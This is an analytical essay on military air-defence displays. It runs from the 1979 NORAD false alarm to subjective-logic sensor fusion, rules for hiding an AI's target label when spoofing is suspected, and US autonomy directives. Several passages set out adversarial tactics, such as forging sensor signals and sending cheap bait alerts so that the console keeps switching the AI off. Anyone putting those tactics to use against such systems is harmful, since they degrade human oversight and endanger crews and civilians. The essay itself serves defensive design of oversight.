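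To fake a mass attack through the sensors, an enemy would have had to imitate the heat of hundreds of rocket motors for the satellites to detect, then produce matching radar echoes a few minutes later. Officers who checked the raw data would then have seen an attack that seemed real, just as a forged radar echo can seem to confirm a ship's false position.

Hiding a real attack might have been easier than faking one. In November 1979, the officers treated the lack of satellite and radar detections as proof that the display was wrong. An enemy who had blinded those sensors without setting off any fault indicator could have led them to dismiss a true warning. One clue would have been that the satellites had also stopped detecting the other heat sources they regularly picked up.

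### What NORAD changed

NORAD opened a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million, and made several changes to its messages and procedures.

| Change | Fault it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests at a separate site | Test data entering NORAD's live computers | Test data entering at a sensor station |
| A check number in each message | Digits that change on the way | Content that was false from the start |
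| A screen showing NORAD's outgoing messages | NORAD not knowing what other posts see | Staff may fail to notice an error |
| Line-check messages without missile counts | A changed digit turning a routine message into an attack | Errors in real warnings |
| SAC compares NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting crews, under most conditions | Crews reacting to one false display | Deceived sensors, or delay in a real attack |

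The sending computer calculates the check number from the message and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if a zero has turned into a 2 on the way, the two results almost certainly differ. But a check number for the simulated attack of November would have matched, because the message arrived exactly as NORAD's computer had composed it.

NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon also kept a secure telephone line open after the June alarm. Staff could use the line to override false computer indications, according to a White House fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980). It helps only if someone on the line has better information than the screens show.

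GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony to Congress in 1985, reports that false warnings had continued and that the system still used incompatible computers. A GAO report from the following year, which The IT Law Wiki summarises, found that the four command posts did not all process and display warning data the same way. Posts could therefore disagree when nothing was wrong, which makes a mismatch weaker evidence of a fault. If harmless differences occur 40 per cent of the time instead of 5, the mismatch in the earlier calculation lowers the chance of an attack only to about 31 per cent, from 50.

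None of the changes gave officers more time. The November 1979 alarm came in a fairly calm period. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argued that the outcome could have been worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Soviet warning systems might also have detected the American precautions. When journalists asked whether that could set off a chain reaction, a defence official replied only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. In June 1980, Odom urged the White House in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to build a command system that could survive a large attack, so that a president would not have to decide "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

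## When a military display should drop the AI's output

In November 1979, officers at the Pentagon could compare the warning computers' conclusion with what the sensors had detected. An AI that fuses the sensors' data before anything reaches the screen prevents this comparison unless the designer builds in a way to make it. In *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, Couch and Miller (2025) propose a pilot display that would allow it. Their slides, from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, cover combat identification, which is deciding whether an aircraft is friendly, neutral or an enemy.

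For each sensor, the software works out how strongly the data support a class, such as "enemy" or "neutral", and how strongly they count against it. The remainder is ignorance, the part that the data leave undecided. The software then combines the results into an overall classification, but the pilot can still see where the sensors disagree. In one example, the overall classification is "enemy" although some of the sensor data point to "neutral". A pilot who had heard that someone nearby was imitating enemy radar could then decide which sensors to rely on, or look for more information first.

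In this design, the pilot makes the final identification and only supervises the sensors, the fusion and the recommendation. Couch and Miller accept that a person cannot take part in every step of a decision if the AI is to speed it up. When the sensors disagree, the design keeps the AI's verdict on the screen with a warning beside it instead of switching to a fallback display. The slides report no tests with pilots.

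### What a fused score hides

Belief, disbelief and ignorance come from subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, describes an opinion about a statement by three numbers that add up to 1:

b + d + u = 1.

Here b is the belief that the statement is true, d is the disbelief, and u is the uncertainty, which Couch and Miller call ignorance. A fourth number, a, is the probability one would assume without any evidence. An opinion corresponds to an ordinary probability of

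P = b + a × u.

With a = 0.5, a sensor that has detected nothing (0, 0, 1) and a sensor with equally strong evidence for both answers (0.5, 0.5, 0) both give a probability of 50 per cent. An operator who sees all three numbers can tell these cases apart, but some of that advantage disappears when the software fuses several sensors.

Couch and Miller's references include Jøsang's consensus operator, a common way of fusing two opinions. *Preliminary Experiments using Subjective Logic for the Polyrepresentation of Information Needs* (2017), a paper on search engines, gives the formulas:

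κ = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / κ

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / κ

u = u₁u₂ / κ

Multiplying each sensor's belief by the other sensor's uncertainty gives more weight to the more certain one. Suppose that a warship's radio receiver gives an opinion of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on whether an aircraft is hostile, and its infrared camera gives the reverse, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Then κ = 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, and

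b = (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.19 ≈ 0.47

d = (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1) / 0.19 ≈ 0.47

u = (0.1 × 0.1) / 0.19 ≈ 0.05.

The two sensors contradict each other, yet the stated uncertainty has fallen from 10 per cent to about 5. The formula treats each opinion as additional evidence, which always lowers the uncertainty. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) explains that the uncertainty tends towards zero as the software fuses more opinions. This makes sense for repeated honest measurements of the same thing, but it is misleading when one of two sensors must be badly wrong.

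An operator cannot tell from the fused numbers that the sensors contradict each other, because two sensors that agree can produce the same result. If the evidence from both is evenly balanced, with opinions of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the fused opinion is again (0.47, 0.47, 0.05). The display therefore has to show that the sensors conflict.

Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic*, use a measure called the degree of conflict. For a yes-or-no question it is the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by both sensors' certainty:

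DC = |P₁ − P₂| × (1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂).

In the example, with a = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, so

DC = 0.70 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57.

| First sensor | Second sensor | Fused opinion | Degree of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.47, 0.47, 0.05) | 0.57 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | (0.47, 0.47, 0.05) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.84, 0.11, 0.05) | 0 |

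The operator would also see the last row if one false signal had deceived both sensors. *A Subjective Logic Formalisation of the Principle of Polyrepresentation for Information Needs* (2017) notes that the consensus operator assumes the opinions it combines are independent. A conflict display cannot reveal a false signal that deceives all the sensors, and fusing their opinions makes the shared error look more certain.

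*Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) describes other fusion methods that treat conflict differently. One essentially discards it, and another turns conflicting beliefs into vague belief, which is belief that one of several answers is right without a preference between them. When the only choices are "hostile" and "not hostile", vague belief amounts to ignorance. High ignorance is a better warning than 5 per cent, but the operator still could not tell whether the sensors disagreed or had detected too little.

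### Choosing which sensor to doubt

Once the display has shown a conflict, the software can give less weight to the doubtful sensor. Trust discounting multiplies that sensor's belief and disbelief by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds the remainder to uncertainty. A factor of 0.25 changes the receiver's opinion from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.025, 0.775). Fusing this with the camera's opinion gives about (0.12, 0.78, 0.10), which is fairly strong evidence that the aircraft is not hostile.

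But if the software discounts the camera instead, the result is (0.78, 0.12, 0.10), fairly strong evidence that the aircraft is hostile. The result depends entirely on which sensor the software or the operator distrusts. An enemy who could make the sensor that is not being spoofed look suspect would not need a very convincing imitation.

The software can also remove one sensor's input completely. Griebel and colleagues describe a formula called cumulative unfusion, which subtracts a known opinion from a fused one. In the example, subtracting the receiver's opinion gives back the camera's (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) exactly. This requires a record of what each sensor contributed, which the designer has to plan for.

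Griebel and colleagues describe methods meant for automated cars, and they tested their own in simulated bad weather. In an earlier version that they build on, the software overwrites older evidence when recent evidence conflicts with it. This rule makes sense when the weather has changed, but on a military console it could replace an accurate record of a track with a spoofer's false data.

### The argument for hiding the AI's verdict

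The main reason to hide the AI's verdict, even when the display already shows that the sensors disagree, is that people find it hard to disregard something they have just read. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, even though the number obviously had nothing to do with the question. A label from a system that is normally right should be at least as hard to ignore, although this experiment did not involve military displays or trained operators.

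A warning beside the label also leaves the operator with a difficult calculation. On the warship described at the beginning, the AI's label was "hostile, 98 per cent", and without the receiver the figure would have been 35 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the receiver's data are false, a reasonable estimate is

0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 35 ≈ 79 per cent.

Nobody will do this calculation while an aircraft approaches, and a console that shows only "98 per cent" and "possible spoofing" does not provide the numbers needed for it. The software could do it, but it would need a good estimate of the chance of spoofing.

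Raw data also allow a second, independent judgement. Suppose the AI wrongly identifies 10 per cent of aircraft and an operator who sees only raw data wrongly identifies 20 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about the same aircraft only 2 per cent of the time. They disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and those are the ones to examine again. If the operator reads the AI's label first and always agrees with it, they never disagree and are both wrong 10 per cent of the time.

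A console could provide much of this benefit by showing the raw data first and revealing the AI's label only after the operator has entered an identification. That takes time, but the operator would not lose the label in cases where it is correct.

### Workload, skill and time

One objection to reverting is that it gives operators more work at the worst moment. If a console shows 40 tracks and an operator needs half a minute to examine the raw data for each, checking them all takes 20 minutes. In the drone experiment, participants with a heavy workload still handled the alerts well but flew their drones through danger areas much more often.

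This objection is much weaker if the console hides the AI's labels only on tracks that depend on the suspect source. If there are three such tracks, the operator needs a minute and a half for them. This approach does not answer the objection when the suspect source is GPS or the ship's own heading, because almost every track depends on those.

The conflict display can overload people too. Couch and Miller's software calculates confidence for and against each class. If four sensors each produce three numbers for each of three classes, there are 36 numbers for one aircraft and 360 for ten. Puscas's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that dashboards intended to explain an AI's reasoning can add complexity that weakens human control. A display that hid the numbers until two sensors disagreed would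 be easier to read, and the plain fallback screen has the same advantage.

Operators also lose the ability to read raw data if the AI does it for them every day. Regular practice with the labels hidden would help, and little is lost by hiding them on an ordinary day. It would also show how accurate people are without the AI, which commanders need to know before deciding whether a fallback is worth using. But practice takes time from other training, and a crew that can identify airliners on a quiet afternoon may do much worse in a battle.

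Falling back to raw data helps little if those data are false too. A forged radar echo looks just as real without the AI's label, and an operator who believes that raw data are genuine may trust the echo more. The fallback is useful only if the enemy has probably not corrupted at least one source. If there is no such source, the operator needs to contact another unit or, if possible, wait.

An operator who has to start from the raw data might not finish before a missile arrives. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water from about 28 kilometres away. The missile arrives in about a minute and a half at 300 metres per second, or about half a minute at 900. For such threats, the crew has to decide in advance what the automatic defences may fire at if spoofing is suspected, because no display will give them enough time to decide during the attack.

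### A comparison that nobody has tested

These arguments depend on how people will behave, so an experiment could settle much of the dispute. No published experiment appears to have given military operators false sensor data and compared their decisions with and without the AI's output. The tests with drone operators, the Plymouth software and airline pilots did not compare displays.

A fair test would need at least four groups. Two would work with the AI's labels, one with genuine inputs and one with false inputs. Two more would use a fallback display, with the inputs split the same way. Without the groups that receive genuine inputs, the experiment could measure how many errors a fallback prevents but not how many it causes.

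Such a test is expensive because it needs many trained operators. After the first deception, participants expect another, so each person provides only one realistic trial of an unexpected attack. If 60 per cent of operators make the right decision with the labels and 80 per cent without them, researchers need about 80 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Four groups would require about 320 operators. A study using students or repeated attacks would be cheaper, but its results would be less applicable to a real crew.

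### When reverting is worth the cost

A simple rule can still show what the decision depends on. Let p be the probability that the input is false. Reverting needlessly, when the input is genuine, causes a loss L, mainly delay and extra work. Reverting when the input is false avoids a net harm H. The expected benefit of reverting is pH and the expected cost is (1 − p)L, so the operator should revert if

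pH > (1 − p)L.

Adding pL to both sides gives p(H + L) > L, and therefore

p > L / (L + H).

The word "net" matters because a fallback does not always lead to the right answer. Suppose that acting on a false label would do 200 units of harm, that the fallback prevents this half the time, and that the extra work counts as 5 units of harm. Then H = 0.5 × 200 − 5 = 95 and L = 5, so the threshold is 5 / 100, or 5 per cent. The operator should revert when the probability that the label is false exceeds 5 per cent, even if the label is probably correct.

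Other situations give very different thresholds. These figures are also invented.

| Situation | L | H | Revert if the chance of spoofing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft, four minutes away | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Same aircraft, but the raw data are probably false too | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Possible missile, half a minute away | 80 | 20 | 80% |

In the second row, the fallback prevents the harm only 10% of the time, so H = 20 − 5 = 15. If it prevented the harm less than 2.5% of the time, H would be negative and reverting would never be worthwhile.

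The rule depends on uncertain inputs. Nobody can put an exact value on a destroyed airliner or a sunken ship, and p is hard to estimate because most alerts may be false, as they would be for drone operators when attacks are rare. Still, an officer can use the rule before a mission to check whether a proposed trigger makes sense. Waiting for proof of spoofing is a mistake if the threshold is 5 per cent, but an automatic switch at the first alert would be dangerous if it is 80 per cent.

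### An enemy who wants the AI switched off

With a threshold as low as 5 per cent, the console may revert needlessly as many as 19 times for each time the input is really false. The enemy can also cause more reversions by sending a crude imitation that the software is sure to recognise. This is much easier to make than a good imitation because it doesn't have to deceive anyone.

The defender loses 5 units to each of these bait signals and 100 to twenty of them, which is more than the 95 that reverting saves in a real spoofing attack. If every fallback lasts ten minutes, six well-spaced alerts an hour are enough to keep the AI switched off. The enemy can also send the bait when real missiles are on their way and the crew badly needs the AI. L might then rise from 5 to 60 and H fall to 40, which would raise the threshold to 60 per cent. A console still set to revert at 5 per cent would switch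 off the AI too readily.

Permanently raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 10 per cent of alerts are normally real and the enemy adds nine bait alerts for every ordinary one. Only 1 per cent are then real, so under the rule the operator should ignore them, and a real spoofing attack can go unnoticed among them. People may also start ignoring alerts without doing this calculation, as the airline pilots did when they turned off a warning system that kept giving false orders.

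A limit on fallbacks per hour would not help much, because the enemy could use up the allowance with bait before the real attack. Requiring two kinds of evidence before a fallback, such as a conflict between sensors and a report from another ship, makes bait harder to produce, but a careful spoofer may leave only one kind, or none.

The better defence is to limit how much the crew loses in each fallback. If the console hides only one label on one track, L might be 0.5 instead of 5, and twenty bait signals would cause a loss of 10 units instead of 100. With H at 99.5, the threshold also falls to 0.5 per cent, so the crew can respond to weaker signs of spoofing without giving the enemy much to gain. Switching off the AI for the whole console still causes a large loss and should require much stronger evidence.

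### A fallback for one air-defence console

The example design below shows how these choices could fit together on the warship introduced at the beginning. It does not describe any real console, and its numbers would need testing.

| Question | Rule on this console |
|---|---|
| What triggers the fallback? | A degree of conflict above 0.3 between two sources for one track, another unit's warning about a specific signal, or the operator's own suspicion |
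| Who decides? | The software hides the AI's output for a single track at once. Only the air-defence officer can hide it for the whole console |
| What disappears? | The word "hostile", the 98 per cent, the red colour of the symbol and any advice to fire |
| What stays? | The object's position, height and speed from radar, the infrared picture, the direction of the transmission (marked "suspect"), and the labels on unaffected tracks |
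| What happens to automatic engagement? | It stops for the affected track, with one exception for close self-defence |
| What happens to past tracks? | The software marks every track that used the suspect data and recalculates it without them |
| How does the AI return? | The officer restores it track by track after a check with a source that the suspected attack could not have reached |

The conflict trigger has to be fairly sensitive. On the warship, the radar data suggested a 40 per cent chance that the object was hostile and the receiver's data 99 per cent. If the corresponding opinions were (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.98, 0, 0.02), the degree of conflict would be

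0.59 × 0.6 × 0.98 ≈ 0.35.

This is well below the 0.57 of the earlier example, although the probabilities are almost as far apart, because the radar data are uncertain and the formula gives little weight to disagreement with an uncertain sensor. A threshold of 0.3 catches this confident forgery, which a threshold of 0.5 would have missed because the genuine evidence against it is weak, but the lower threshold also causes more false alerts.

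Suppose the object is 60 kilometres away and approaching at 230 metres per second, which gives the operator a little over four minutes. The label disappears, and the radar shows the object at a steady height of 10,000 metres. The infrared picture is too coarse to identify the aircraft type. The operator compares the track with the published air routes, calls the aircraft on the civil emergency frequency and asks another ship for its radar picture. These checks may identify an airliner, but they may also leave the object unidentified, since an attacker could fly at an airliner's height and speed and stay silent on the radio. In that case, the officer at least knows that the hostile label was based mainly on the receiver's data.

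Stopping automatic engagement only for the affected track keeps the ship's other defences working. An exception to this stop would let close-range weapons fire at an object flying below 50 metres and approaching at more than 200 metres per second, whatever its label. Airliners would not normally fly that low and fast near a warship. The exception depends on radar, so an enemy who could forge a low, fast echo could make the ship waste ammunition. The officer would also need a way to turn off the exception near an airport or when friendly aircraft are flying low.

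Past tracks also need correcting, which is easy to forget. The receiver may have accepted false signals for an hour before anyone became suspicious, and the software may have used them to label other aircraft. The console should go back to the earliest time at which the deception could have started, remove the receiver's contributions from the fused tracks, and alert any ships that received the affected tracks. It should keep the original tracks for investigators, clearly marked. These corrections cannot undo everything. For example, they cannot recover pictures of an aircraft that the crew neglected because a false label made them point the camera at another.

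The AI's output should not return automatically when the alert stops, because an enemy could then switch the output off and on at will. Before restoring a label, the console prompts the operator to identify the object from the raw data, then shows the AI's recalculated identification beside the operator's. Any disagreement is a reason to check again. The receiver is excluded from sensor fusion until technicians have tested it, or until the spoofing has clearly stopped and the receiver's stored data have been cleared.

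### What official documents require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers both weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own and systems that find or identify targets for a person to approve. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, along with software errors and poor interaction between people and machines. It requires the armed services to design AI-enabled weapons that can withstand spoofing and other adversarial attacks.

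The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack as the commander and operator intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The console in the example follows that rule when it stops automatic engagement of a suspect track.

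The directive requires a way to deactivate functions but does not specify what the operator should see afterwards. A console could arguably comply even if switching off the AI left a blank space where the label had been, with no raw data in its place. Feedback on the system's status might not reveal spoofing, since a spoofed sensor can still be working normally.

The rules also leave out many of the systems that an enemy might deceive. They do not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so they probably do not cover a language model that summarises reports for a headquarters. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need, provided they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The interface rules still apply to them.

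These rules may soon change. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 called for faster military use of AI and required a new version of the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days to review and update it, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement by early December.

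Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. According to the revision, people now start actions, but future AI systems are expected to start them while people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always takes part in critical decisions. If monitoring becomes the operator's main task, a display that reveals false input will matter more, because the system may act before anyone asks to see the raw data.

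Other official guidance deals with the problem only in general terms. Puscas describes interfaces as a way for operators to monitor a weapon and, if necessary, deactivate or override it. She adds that interfaces have to be easy to use and that operators need proper training, both of which become harder to achieve as weapons include more AI. A 2022 US National Academies report on teams of people and AI called for research on how to make an AI's workings visible to the people who supervise it. The US military's human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, has long included the rule that a display should make its own failure obvious. That rule helps when a screen freezes, but it doesn't cover a working screen that accurately shows false data.

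Written requirements also do not guarantee that anyone carries them out. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must confirm that someone will monitor changes in its data inputs that could cause failures. A 2021 memo encourages monitoring of military AI more widely. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. Some projects were still at an early stage. Without such monitoring, a crew would have no record of how often its spoofing alerts had been right, and could only guess at the probability of spoofing when deciding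 whether to revert.
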